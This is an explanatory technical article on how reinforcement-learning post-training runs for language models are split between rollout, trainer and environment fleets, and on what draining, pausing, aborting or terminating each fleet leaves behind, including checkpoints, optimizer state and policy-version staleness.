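# Stopping reinforcement-learning post-training runs with separate rollout and training fleets

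## How a reinforcement-learning run is split between fleets

Reinforcement-learning post-training comes late in the development of a large language model, after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a fixed collection. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it mainly for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and for agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using tools.

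A large run of this kind usually occupies several groups of machines, or fleets, at once. Some machines generate attempts, others host the computers on which the model acts, and others compute the changes to the weights. "Stop the run" can therefore mean different things. An engineer can shut down the machines that change the weights while thousands of others keep generating attempts, or shut down the generating machines while the training machines still have finished attempts to process. Almost all the public evidence about such stops comes from engineers who were preparing for crashes or for preemption, in which machines are taken from one job and given to a more urgent one. No public account describes a frontier run that was halted because someone ordered it.

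### From attempts to new weights

Reinforcement learning generates much of its training data during the run, from the model's own attempts at tasks, whereas pretraining uses text that already exists. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the process as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it chooses each next token (a word or part of a word) or action. A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one attempt at a task, including the reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Each update of the weights produces a new policy version. Rollouts soon become outdated because the next update replaces the version that produced them, so the machines have to keep generating new ones throughout training.

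Many current systems turn scores into updates by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *μ* is the group's mean reward, *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model tries a programming task four times and passes the tests once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure has one of about −0.58. The training program then computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move every weight so that the tokens of the successful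 rollout become more likely and those of the failed ones less likely.

If all four attempts had failed, every reward would have equaled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate. It takes as much compute to generate as any other group but contributes nothing to the update. Under this formula, a rollout's advantage also depends on the other attempts at the same task, so three finished rollouts out of four can't be used until the last one finishes. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, avoids this dependence by training a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt should go, but the critic's state then has to be saved too.

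### One coding task, from prompt to weight transfer

*Miles v0.1* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run small enough to follow from end to end. The company RadixArk used its training system, Miles, to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, on tasks that the model solves by typing commands at a terminal. Of the run's 64 Nvidia GPUs, 32 generated rollouts and 32 trained the model.

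A task begins as a prompt from a dataset. The system starts eight attempts at it, each in its own sandbox, an isolated, disposable computer that already holds the task's files. The system sends the prompt to an inference engine, a program that runs a model to produce text. The model writes some reasoning and then a command. The command runs in the sandbox, and the engine appends the output to the conversation and continues from there. This repeats for at most 30 turns or one hour.

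Between turns, the engine keeps its KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let it continue a text without reprocessing all of it. A session in this run could reach 65,536 tokens, and reprocessing that much text at every turn would waste a lot of computation. The system therefore sends each later turn to the processors whose memory already holds the session's cache, which gave a cache hit rate of 96%. The cached values depend on the weights as well as the text, so a new policy version would have computed different values.

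When an attempt ends, the task's test script grades it and the system deletes the sandbox. Once all eight attempts in a group have finished, the group enters the rollout buffer, where it waits for training. The training machines take 64 rollouts at a time from the buffer (eight attempts at each of eight tasks) and compute one update. The median step took 263 seconds. The system then copies the new policy version to the inference engines, which pause to install it and then resume. This copying is called weight transfer.

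Up to 128 rollouts were in progress at any moment, twice as many as one update consumed. Roughly 90 to 100 of them were generating text, and many of the others were waiting for a command to finish in a sandbox. Even in this modest run, a sudden stop would have interrupted more than a full batch of rollouts, spread over inference engines and sandboxes.

### The parts and their hardware

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is the best public description of a much larger system. It describes how Reflection, an AI company, trained its first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The system has the same parts as the Miles run, but they are further apart.

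The rollout fleet is a group of GPUs that run inference engines, the same kind of software that serves finished models to customers. The trainer is the group of GPUs that computes gradients and produces new policy versions. Each trainer GPU holds a slice of the model and exchanges results with the others many times per update, so these GPUs need very fast connections. Rollout engines communicate with each other much less, and each can work on its own set of conversations.

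Environments, meaning whatever the model acts on during a rollout, mostly need ordinary processors. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which trained a model to operate desktop software, ran the desktops on 70 machines without GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud and connected them to the GPU cluster through a relay. The policy's weights stayed on the GPU cluster. Reflection spread its sandboxes across more than 20 clusters, two cloud providers and four regions.

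Graders vary more in the hardware they need. A test script can run on the same kind of machine as a sandbox, while a language model acting as a judge needs its own GPUs. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes putting all graders on a separate cluster so that they would not compete with the trainer and the inference engines for memory. In Reflection's system, a judge model with fixed weights reviewed some of the rollouts that had passed the automated tests and could overrule the pass.

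Software called the controller assigns tasks, tracks policy versions and starts or restarts the other parts. Reflection's controller handles only messages and references, while bulky data such as rollouts and weights move directly between the machines that need them. Stopping the controller is therefore separate from cutting the connections that carry the data.

Weight transfer is separate from saving a checkpoint, which is a stored copy of the training state from which a run can restart. Reflection's rollout engines read new weights directly from the trainer's memory, without waiting for anything to be written to disk, so thousands of GPUs can be running the newest policy version while the latest checkpoint still holds an earlier one. Reflection's checkpoints contain the weights, the state of the optimizer (the running averages that the training program uses to size each change), the training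 counters and the position in the stream of tasks.

### Synchronous, semi-synchronous and fully asynchronous layouts

The simplest layout has no separate fleets. In a synchronous run, the same GPUs generate a complete batch of rollouts, compute an update from it, and then generate the next batch with the new weights. *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of sixteen open-source training libraries, notes that this layout needs fewer GPUs and that weight transfer adds almost no overhead because the weights are already on the right machines. It is also the easiest layout to stop cleanly, because between an update and the next batch there are no unfinished rollouts and no finished ones waiting to be used for training.

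Long rollouts made this arrangement slow. An inference engine generates a rollout one token at a time because each token depends on all those before it. More machines can run more rollouts in parallel, but they do little to speed up any single one, so a batch takes as long as its longest rollout. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, a rollout of 2,000 tokens takes 40 seconds and one of 64,000 takes more than 21 minutes. Hugging Face says a single mathematics or coding rollout ranges from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. It calculates that a batch of 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each, on a model with 32 billion parameters, would take about 3.7 hours on one H100 GPU and about 28 minutes on eight.

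Response lengths are also very uneven. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest 1% of responses in its workloads were more than ten times as long as the median, so most machines finish early and sit idle. Dropping the slow attempts would solve the scheduling problem, but Hu and colleagues argue that these attempts contain the most valuable reasoning and that dropping them would bias training toward short answers. Tool use makes completion times even more uneven, since a command may return in a second or run for many minutes.

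Estimates of the share of running time spent on generation range from about half to over 90%. Hu and colleagues put it at 50% to 80% of each step, and Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, cite about 80%. Both groups propose faster systems, so they have some reason to focus on demanding workloads. Gholipour and colleagues, who were not promoting a system of their own, measured lower shares of 49% of an average synchronous step on ordinary requests and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. They also collect earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90%. Rollout length seems to explain most of the variation, and rollouts have been getting longer.

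A semi-synchronous layout removes some of the waiting. While the trainer works on one batch, the rollout fleet generates the next with weights that are one version old, which engineers often call "one-step-off" training. The two fleets still synchronize at the end of every batch, so a rollout that takes longer than the training step delays both. Tian and colleagues describe the resulting gains as modest for that reason.

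In a fully asynchronous layout, the rollout fleet generates continuously, starting new rollouts as old ones end, with no pause between batches. The trainer takes whatever groups have finished when it needs a batch. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting an update once the buffer holds enough completed rollouts. Because generation and training need processors at the same time, they normally run on separate GPUs. Miles will not start a fully asynchronous run on shared GPUs, and every library in Hugging Face's survey that achieved real overlap between generation and training ran them on separate GPUs.

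The main drawback of full asynchrony is staleness, the number of policy versions between the weights that generated a rollout and the weights the trainer is updating with it. A rollout that starts under version 10 may reach the trainer when the current version is 13. More work is also in flight at any given time, and there is no natural moment when all of it is finished.

### How LongCat's system keeps several versions running

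One large-scale example is DORA, the system that Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, uses to train its LongCat models. Most asynchronous systems run a single policy version across the rollout fleet, or try to, and then have to decide what happens to unfinished rollouts when a new version arrives. In DORA, Hu and colleagues let several versions run at the same time. The controller assigns each task a version when it sends the task out, and that version generates the whole rollout, however long it takes. New tasks go to engines that hold the latest weights.

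A limit, *K*, on how many policy versions can generate at the same time keeps old versions from lingering. With *K* set to 3, versions 8, 9 and 10 can generate together, but version 11 cannot start until every rollout from version 8 has gone to the trainer. One extremely long rollout can still hold up the system, though later than in a synchronous run. As the old versions run out of work, the system reassigns their machines to newer versions and moves the remaining rollouts elsewhere, along with their KV caches. A cache can be tens of gigabytes, but moving it is worthwhile because any engine with the same policy version can use it unchanged.

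On 128 GPUs with a 32-billion-parameter model, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous run. Meituan also used it in production on 4,096 non-Nvidia accelerators to train a model of about 500 billion parameters. Rollouts there ran 3.6 times as fast as in the company's synchronous system on mathematics and tool-assisted reasoning, and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks. Those figures cover generation only; Hu and colleagues report that the whole process ran two to four times as fast. They did not compare DORA with the public asynchronous systems. Learning was somewhat slower per step with a limit of 3 than with a limit of 1, which offsets some of the extra speed.

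Reflection's engines instead switch to new weights in the middle of a rollout, so the beginning and end of one attempt may come from different policy versions. The system records which version produced each token. The choice of design matters when freezing a run, because a paused DORA rollout needs its old weights back, while a paused Beam rollout can continue under newer ones.

Separate fleets and asynchronous training usually go together, but training can also be asynchronous on shared GPUs. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system in which generation and training take turns on the same GPUs. When enough rollouts have finished, the system interrupts the others at the next token, saves their KV caches, trains, and then resumes them under the new weights. Sharing GPUs this way seems to give up little speed. In Hu and colleagues' own comparison on 128 GPUs, DORA was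 only 1.11 times as fast as a system that shared its GPUs and carried unfinished rollouts over from one model version to the next. The gain seems to come mostly from not waiting for the slowest rollout, and less from running generation and training on separate GPUs. Separate fleets can also leave GPUs idle if they are poorly divided between generation and training, for up to 60% of a step in an eight-GPU test by Tian and colleagues.

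Even DeepSeek's arrangement is partly split, because the sandboxes run on a platform outside the GPU pool. Halting the GPUs would stop generation and learning at once but leave the sandboxes running.

### Scale in 2026

Reports from 2026 show how widely the division of labor varies among runs with separate fleets.

| Run | Trainer | Rollout fleet | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | up to 1,920 GPUs | up to 8,576 GPUs | sandboxes in more than 20 clusters |
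| *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates computers | 256 GPUs | 256 GPUs | up to 2,000 active at once |
| *Miles v0.1* | 32 GPUs | 32 GPUs | one sandbox per rollout |
| *Mage-VL-Cowork* | 24 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 1,120 desktop slots |

Reflection's reinforcement-learning campaign ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs and generated more than 100 million rollouts. The company's pretraining run was shorter and used fewer GPUs, taking 21.9 days on 6,144. During the campaign, the rollout fleet varied from 3.9 to 5.4 times the size of the trainer, and Reflection resized the trainer across five configurations without losing its training state. Environments can outnumber everything else in a run. At DeepSeek, training required millions of sandboxes at the same time. A count of the GPUs in a run would leave out these environments, and it might change from one week to the next.

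All these figures come from companies that release their models' weights or their training software. Reflection believes its run is among the largest by any "open lab", which excludes closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those three publish little about how they lay out their runs. They also train reasoning models and agents, and face the same long rollouts and idle processors, so it is reasonable to guess that they use some form of asynchronous training. They have not made public whether they keep separate fleets, share devices as DeepSeek does, or do something else.

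## What the trainer holds, and how policy versions tie the fleets together

A rollout engine that crashes can reload its weights from another machine, but much of the trainer's state exists only on the trainer. For training to continue properly, a checkpoint has to hold everything the trainer would have used to compute its next update. The weights that the rollout fleet runs are only a small part of that.

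### What a trainer checkpoint contains

Most of the rest belongs to the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual choice is Adam or its close variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages, called moments, for every weight in the model. If *g* is the latest gradient for one weight, the optimizer computes

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

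and changes the weight by −*η* · *m* / (√*v* + *ε*), where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the overall size of each change, and *ε* is a tiny constant. The first moment, *m*, smooths the direction of recent gradients. The second, *v*, tracks how large they have been, so that weights with small gradients still move about as far as weights with large ones. At the common settings of *β*₁ = 0.9 and *β*₂ = 0.999, *m* reflects roughly the last ten steps and *v* roughly the last thousand.

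When the trainer restarts, it has to restore Adam's moments and step count together, along with the weights. If both are reset, Adam applies its start-up correction, which scales the moments up during the first steps, before they have had time to build. The first update then moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small or noisy its gradient. Restoring the step count without the moments can be worse. In a run thousands of steps old, the correction has faded to nothing, and the first update would be about three times the learning rate (0.1 divided by √0.001).

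The checkpoint also needs the trainer's position in the learning-rate schedule. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a run whose learning rate fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ over 300 steps. A trainer that stopped near the end of that schedule and restarted it from the beginning would resume at about ten times the intended rate. Saving the state of the random-number generators lets the resumed program draw the same numbers the original would have drawn next, for instance when it shuffles data.

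Some algorithms also train a critic, which has its own weights and moments, so a critic as large as the policy doubles the checkpoint. Some methods use a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy, to keep the policy from drifting too far. Because the reference model is frozen, it only needs to be stored once. Small pieces of learning state can also be held outside the trainer. For example, one algorithm in prime-rl, Prime Intellect's training library, scores each agent in a game against a running average of that agent's past rewards. The controller keeps those averages only in memory. According to Prime Intellect, they reset to zero after a restart and take about 20 rollouts per agent to recover.

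It isn't settled how much losing the optimizer's moments would harm a reinforcement-learning run. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a general study of language-model checkpointing, treats optimizer state as essential to a successful restart. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found evidence that reinforcement learning might be an exception. They measured how well the stored first moment lined up with the next gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The result was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates fixed examples, and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They then trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no moments, and on average it roughly matched AdamW in mathematics and beat it in coding. The old first moment may therefore be of little use to a resumed run.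 But training without moments from the start, at a learning rate chosen for that purpose, is different from erasing them halfway through an AdamW run, and the second moment still controls the size of AdamW's steps.

### How large the checkpoint is

*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights of a 235-billion-parameter model at 470 GB, at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. The rollout fleet runs this copy. The trainer normally also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, called the master weights, and applies its updates to that. The master weights take 940 GB, as does each of Adam's two moments, for a total of about 2.8 TB, six times the size of the 16-bit weights. The trainer can usually recreate the 16-bit copy by rounding the master weights, so it doesn't have to save both. Saving both would bring the total to about 3.3 TB.

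Muon, a newer optimizer that several large projects have adopted, shrinks the optimizer state by storing one moment where Adam stores two, as *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) notes. Compressing Adam's moments to 8 bits cuts their size roughly fourfold, according to *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025).

| Optimizer | Bytes per parameter, including master weights | Total for 235 billion parameters |
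|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 12 | 2.82 TB |
| Muon | 8 | 1.88 TB |
| AdamW with 8-bit moments | about 6 | about 1.4 TB |
| SGD | 4 | 0.94 TB |

The Muon figure is slightly too low in practice, because developers commonly train some parts of the model, such as the embeddings and output layer, with AdamW.

### What a weights-only copy loses

Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, has separate commands for saving a model to train further and saving it to generate text. According to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*, the first stores the full training state, including Adam's moments, and the second stores only the weights. Someone who has only the weights can start a new training run from them but can't continue the old one exactly, because the moments, the step count and the place in the schedule are missing. Rounding may also have erased some of the learning.

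In bf16, the usual 16-bit format, neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At a typical learning rate of 10⁻⁶, one update moves a weight by around 0.000001, so rounding to the nearest available value leaves the 16-bit copy unchanged. The master weight has to move in the same direction for about 60 steps before the 16-bit copy changes.

This happens to nearly every weight. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two copies while training a 30-billion-parameter model. In a typical step, more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed, but only about 0.6% of the 16-bit ones did. The paper found similarly sparse 16-bit changes in models of up to 671 billion parameters. Gao and Gao measured 0.4% to 0.5% on a much smaller model and estimated that its 16-bit copy trailed the master weights by 50 to 150 steps.

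In Gao and Gao's experiments, the master weights sometimes performed much worse than their 16-bit copy. At one point in a coding run, the 16-bit copy solved 59.8% of the test problems and the master weights solved 9.1%. Only the 16-bit copy had generated rollouts, so the small differences stored in the master weights had never been tested. Of nine runs with ordinary rounding, five showed a gap of at least 12 points at some checkpoint, though only two did at the end. Rounding the saved master weights to bf16 in the usual way recovered the better model, while converting them to a finer 16-bit format did not. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, and many of the settings had a single run, so the results don't show that a frontier model would have gaps this large. It is safest to save the master weights and record how the system rounds them for the rollout fleet.

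### What training libraries save

OpenRLHF's *Checkpointing*, RLinf's *Checkpoint Resume* and Prime Intellect's *Training* document three open-source libraries that handle the essentials the same way but leave different things to the user.

| Library | What a full checkpoint includes | When it saves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | weights, optimizer, schedule, position in the dataset; critic only on request | at an interval the user sets |
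| RLinf | weights, optimizer, schedule, random-number state, position in the dataset | at a set interval, 50 steps in one example |
| prime-rl (Prime Intellect) | weights, optimizer, schedule, progress counters; the controller separately saves its own progress and position in the data | never, unless the user turns saving on |

Prime Intellect's open-source library leaves checkpoints off by default to save disk space, and the basic option for turning them on saves only at the end of training. AReaL, another open-source library, also leaves its recovery checkpoints off by default. An engineer who kills a run started with either library's default settings permanently loses the optimizer state. OpenRLHF has an option that saves disk space by keeping only models in a ready-to-use format, but a run that uses it can't be resumed.

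A complete checkpoint may also work only on the hardware layout that produced it. Each trainer GPU saves its own slice of the model. To resume from one of RLinf's checkpoint formats, a run needs every slice, the same number of training processes, and the same assignment of slices to processes. If the original machines have gone to another job, the run may be unable to restart on the ones available. OpenRLHF provides a conversion tool for runs that resume on a different number of GPUs.

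### Policy versions and staleness

None of these libraries needs to save anything from the rollout engines, because the engines hold only a copy of weights from the trainer. The policy version number identifies which version of the weights an engine has. prime-rl calls the starting model version 0 and, like Reflection's system, labels every token with the version that generated it.

Since a long rollout can span several updates, its tokens can differ in staleness. Prime Intellect calculates the staleness of each token and uses the highest value for the whole rollout. Suppose a rollout begins under version 10 and finishes under version 13, then waits in the buffer until the trainer is updating version 15. Its oldest tokens have a staleness of 5, because three versions passed during generation and two while the rollout was in the buffer.

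### Correcting for old rollouts

Stale rollouts are a problem because the basic mathematics of GRPO assumes that the rollouts came from the policy under training. An older version made different choices, so its rollouts contain too many of some actions and too few of others. The standard remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio

*w* = *π*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(token) / *π*ᵍᵉⁿ(token)

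where the top is the token's probability under the version being updated and the bottom is its probability under the version that generated it.

Suppose a task has two possible approaches, A, which earns a reward of 1, and B, which earns 0. Version 10 of the policy chooses A 20% of the time, and version 11 chooses it 30% of the time. In 100 rollouts from version 10, A appears 20 times, for an average reward of 0.20, but version 11 would average 0.30. Weighting each A by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 gives the correct average for version 11, 20 × 1.5 / 100 = 0.30. *Train with Async GRPO*, the guide to asynchronous training in NVIDIA's NeMo RL library, lists this correction as required for convergence. Without it, the gradients are biased and training can become unstable.

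The trainer can recompute the ratio's numerator at any time. For the denominator, the inference engine must record each token's probability as it generates the rollout, and the system must store those probabilities with the text.

The correction gets less reliable as the two versions drift apart. The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new version, the rollout is about 21,000 times as likely. A few extreme ratios can then dominate an update and make the gradient very noisy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) links this problem to the long tail of the ratios. Most systems therefore apply the correction token by token and limit or discard extreme ratios. IcePop, one method in prime-rl, keeps a token only if its ratio is between 0.2 and 5. The library's default method uses the difference between the two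 probabilities instead of their ratio. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.006 has a ratio of 6, so IcePop discards it, but the default method keeps it because the probability has changed by only 0.005.

There is a further complication. Inference engines and training programs do their arithmetic slightly differently, so they can give a token different probabilities even with identical weights. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, separate the two effects by splitting the ratio in two:

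*π*ₙₑw / *μ*ₒₗd = (*π*ₒₗd / *μ*ₒₗd) × (*π*ₙₑw / *π*ₒₗd)

Here *μ* is the inference engine's probability and *π* is the trainer's. For example, the engine might record 0.20 for a token when the trainer would have computed 0.21 with the same old weights and computes 0.30 with the current ones. The total ratio of 1.5 is then the product of 1.05 for the difference in software and about 1.43 for staleness. Guan and colleagues argue that the software difference needs a tight limit in both directions, while the limit on staleness should depend on whether the update makes the token more or less likely.

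The middle figure, 0.21, is hard to get because computing it requires the trainer's program and the old weights, which newer weights have usually overwritten by the time the rollout reaches the trainer. One solution is to keep snapshots of past versions. For a 235-billion-parameter model with rollouts up to eight versions old, eight 16-bit snapshots would take about 3.8 TB, more than the full AdamW state. Storing only the differences between versions should take far less space, because few 16-bit weights change at each step. *SparseRL-Sync* describes a method for sending weights over a network that shrinks each transfer by a factor of roughly 60 to 100 without losing any information. Guan and colleagues settle on a less demanding approximation, using a moving average of recent policies in place of the old one. A run that uses this method must also save the averaged model in its checkpoint.

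### The maximum-age rule

Because the correction weakens as the policy versions get further apart, many systems also limit how old a rollout can be. NVIDIA's library has a setting for the maximum age in training steps. With a maximum of 1, the trainer can use a rollout from version 10 at steps 10 and 11, and the system discards it at step 12. prime-rl has a default limit of 8 versions, and it removes only the tokens that exceed the limit rather than the whole rollout.

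Some systems enforce the limit in advance by capping the number of rollouts in progress or waiting. *Unleashing Efficient Asynchronous RL Post-Training via Staleness-Constrained Rollout Coordination* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual cap, which is (*η* + 1) times the batch size, where *η* is the maximum staleness (not the learning rate above). With batches of 512 and a maximum staleness of 8, the cap is 4,608 rollouts. Once the system reaches the cap, it starts no new rollouts until the trainer uses some.

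Li and colleagues found that a higher limit on rollout age kept the trainer busier but slowed learning per step in a 7-billion-parameter model. How old rollouts can get before they endanger training depends heavily on the algorithm. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), training collapsed with rollouts ten steps old, even with the best of the clipping and masking methods compared. *COPC* (2026), which corrects the advantages as well as the probabilities, reports that its gains persist at 64 steps. The maximum age is therefore part of a run's training recipe, and a resumed run should keep the same one.

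### When the trainer restarts behind the fleet

Version numbers work only if the trainer and the rollout fleet agree on which policy each number refers to. Suppose the trainer saves a checkpoint at step 90 and fails after producing version 97. The rollout fleet keeps generating with version 97. The trainer restarts from its checkpoint, so it holds version 90 and receives rollouts from a policy seven updates ahead.

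The maximum-age rule might not catch these rollouts, because a simple check only rejects rollouts that are too old, and these have a staleness of −7. Importance sampling still works in principle, since the trainer can compare version 90's probabilities with those recorded under version 97. But the run is now learning from the behavior of a policy whose last seven updates it has lost, so it is no longer an ordinary continuation from its checkpoint.

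The trainer's next update produces a second version 91, whose weights differ from the first because they were trained on different rollouts. When the trainer reaches version 97 again, any leftover rollout from the first version 97 will appear to come from the current weights. Stored KV caches can cause the same problem. prime-rl tags them with the policy version, so reusing a number could pair old cached values with new weights unless the restart clears the caches.

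One fix is to return the rollout fleet to the checkpoint's policy version. Prime Intellect describes how, in prime-rl, the inference server can stay up while the trainer restarts, and the controller sends it the weights from the checkpoint. Both sides then hold version 90, but the run has to repeat seven updates, along with the rollouts that went into them. That takes about half an hour at 263 seconds a step, the median in the Miles run, or seven hours at an hour a step.

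Moving the trainer forward to version 97 is harder because the rollout fleet holds that version only as 16-bit weights, without the optimizer moments or the small changes that rounding removed. Loading those weights into the trainer would make the version numbers match but would not restore the lost training state. Shutting down the trainer also does not erase the newest policy, which can remain on hundreds of inference machines after the trainer's own copy is gone.

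Partial checkpoints can create a subtler mismatch. To save time and storage, *LayerCheck* (2026) saves a model's fast-changing layers more often than its slow-changing ones. After a failure, it combines the latest saved copy of each layer and continues from the step where training stopped. The restored model might have a step count of 97 but contain some layers from step 90. The rollout fleet would never have run that combination of weights, so the trainer would have to send it to the fleet before generation continued.

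### Saving at every step

Chen and colleagues argue for saving a checkpoint at every step to avoid the problem. Their system, RobustRL, restarts a failed trainer while the rollout fleet keeps working, so agreement between the two is especially important. In pretraining, a step takes seconds, and engineers usually save every few tens or hundreds of steps. A reinforcement-learning step can take minutes or hours, so a short pause to save at each one adds relatively little time.

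In tests by Chen and colleagues, copying the state from the GPUs to ordinary memory stopped the trainer for about three seconds, and they give five seconds as an upper limit. Writing the copy to disk took about ten seconds more, but this happened in the background. Three seconds is 1% of a five-minute step but would add 60% to a five-second pretraining step. In an asynchronous run, the rollout fleet can continue generating during the pause. The pause hardly varied with model size because each GPU saves only its own slice, though this holds only if larger models get more GPUs. Chen and colleagues also describe the pause as the time needed to save weights, so their timings may leave out the master weights and moments. If so, a full save would involve about six times as much data.

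Storage is the larger problem. A 235-billion-parameter model saving 2.8 TB every 263 seconds would write more than 900 TB a day. Almost nobody would keep all of that, and prime-rl can delete all but the most recent checkpoints. Keeping three would take about 8.5 TB. *FFTrainer* (2025) reduces the load further by removing redundant data and storing each machine's state in a neighboring machine's memory. This protects a run if one machine fails, but the copies are lost if the operator releases the whole group of machines, so resuming the run later still requires a copy on disk.

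Even when the trainer saves a checkpoint at every step, the rollout fleet can be one version ahead of the newest complete checkpoint. Chen and colleagues could send new weights to the rollout fleet in about six seconds, less time than it took to write a checkpoint to disk. A crash after the weights arrived but before the save finished would leave the fleet running, say, version 97 while the newest complete checkpoint held version 96. Waiting for the save to finish before sending the weights prevents this mismatch, but makes the delay at every step slightly longer.

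A planned stop is easier to handle than a crash, because the operator can let the current update finish, save once, and check that the rollout fleet and the checkpoint have the same version before shutting anything down. Saving at every step matters most when a run stops too suddenly for the operator to do this.

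## Draining, pausing, aborting and terminating

An operator who plans a stop has to decide what happens to the unfinished work and whether the programs stay loaded on the machines. Draining a fleet means giving it no new work and letting the current work finish. Pausing freezes the work so it can continue later from the same point. Aborting discards the unfinished work but leaves the programs running, ready for other work. Terminating ends the programs and releases the machines. An operator can combine these, for instance by draining the rollout fleet for ten minutes, aborting whatever is left and then terminating the fleet's programs.

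For the rollout fleet, the unit of work is a rollout. For the trainer, it is one update, so draining the trainer means finishing the current update, and aborting means throwing away the gradient before the optimizer applies it. (A trainer that stops while the optimizer is changing the weights may hold a mixture of old and new values, and has to reload a checkpoint.)

The table shows what each kind of stop leaves behind if the operator saves nothing extra. The times for aborting and terminating are rough estimates.

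| Stop | Fleet | GPU memory | Main memory | Disk | Time to take effect | Machines freed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | Rollout | weights | finished rollouts | last checkpoint's weights | minutes to hours | no |
| Drain | Trainer | weights and optimizer state after the update | counters, data position | last checkpoint | up to one training step | no |
| Pause | Rollout | weights; KV cache unless cleared | text of unfinished rollouts | last checkpoint's weights | about a second | no |
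| Pause | Trainer | weights and optimizer state, unless moved | counters, data position | last checkpoint | about a second, plus any time spent moving state | no |
| Abort | Rollout | weights | partial text, if the controller keeps it | last checkpoint's weights | seconds | no |
| Abort | Trainer | weights and optimizer state from before the update | counters, data position | last checkpoint | seconds | no |
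| Terminate | Rollout | nothing | nothing | last checkpoint's weights | seconds | yes |
| Terminate | Trainer | nothing | nothing | last checkpoint | seconds | yes |

Termination is quick, but restarting is slower because the model has to be loaded from scratch. This takes from 30 to more than 100 seconds, according to the open-source inference engine project vLLM (2025).

A program can also give up its GPU memory without releasing the machine, which vLLM calls sleeping. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* describes two levels. Level 1 moves the weights to main memory, and level 2 discards them, which suits an engine that is about to receive new weights. Both levels discard the KV cache and are at least 18 times as fast as a full reload. In one example from vLLM, sleeping frees 80 GiB on each GPU and keeps only 2.35 GiB per GPU in main memory. A paused trainer can also free its GPU memory. *Miles v0.1* reports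 that moving the trainer's state off its GPUs took 24 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model, and moving it back took 8.9 seconds. When the optimizer state was already on disk, the times fell to 5.2 and 1.3 seconds.

GPUs that stop generating rollouts can go straight to other work in the same run. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes a system built by Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Alibaba that moves machines between generating rollouts and training. Switching from generation to training took 8.5 seconds on average, and switching back took 3.5 seconds, without ending any programs.

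### The pause at every weight transfer

Most asynchronous runs already pause generation many times a day, because the engines have to install each new policy version. If they do this without waiting for unfinished rollouts, engineers call it an in-flight update. Suppose a rollout has reached token 10,000 under version 10 when the trainer finishes version 11:

1. The controller tells the engines to pause. They freeze their requests and keep the text generated so far.
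2. The trainer sends version 11, and the engines load it and change their version label.
3. The engines either discard the KV cache or keep it. (Some systems discard it just before loading the weights.)
4. The engines resume. If they discarded the cache, they first reprocess the 10,000 tokens with the new weights, and then generate token 10,001.

The finished rollout contains tokens from both versions. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* therefore recommends using importance sampling with this kind of update. vLLM can return a list showing which version produced each token, but the controller can supply any text as the version label, and vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* notes that the engine doesn't check it. In the Miles run, which had an update every 263 seconds, an hour-long rollout could contain tokens from about 14 versions.

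Keeping the KV cache avoids the reprocessing, but the new weights then work from values that the old weights computed. The engine still records the probabilities it used to choose the tokens, so importance sampling still has its denominator. However, neither the old nor the new weights alone would reproduce those probabilities. NVIDIA's library discards the cache by default. vLLM's main guide describes a setting that does the same, but according to another page of its documentation, the engine ignores that setting when it freezes requests. An engineer who depends on clearing the cache should test it on the installed version.

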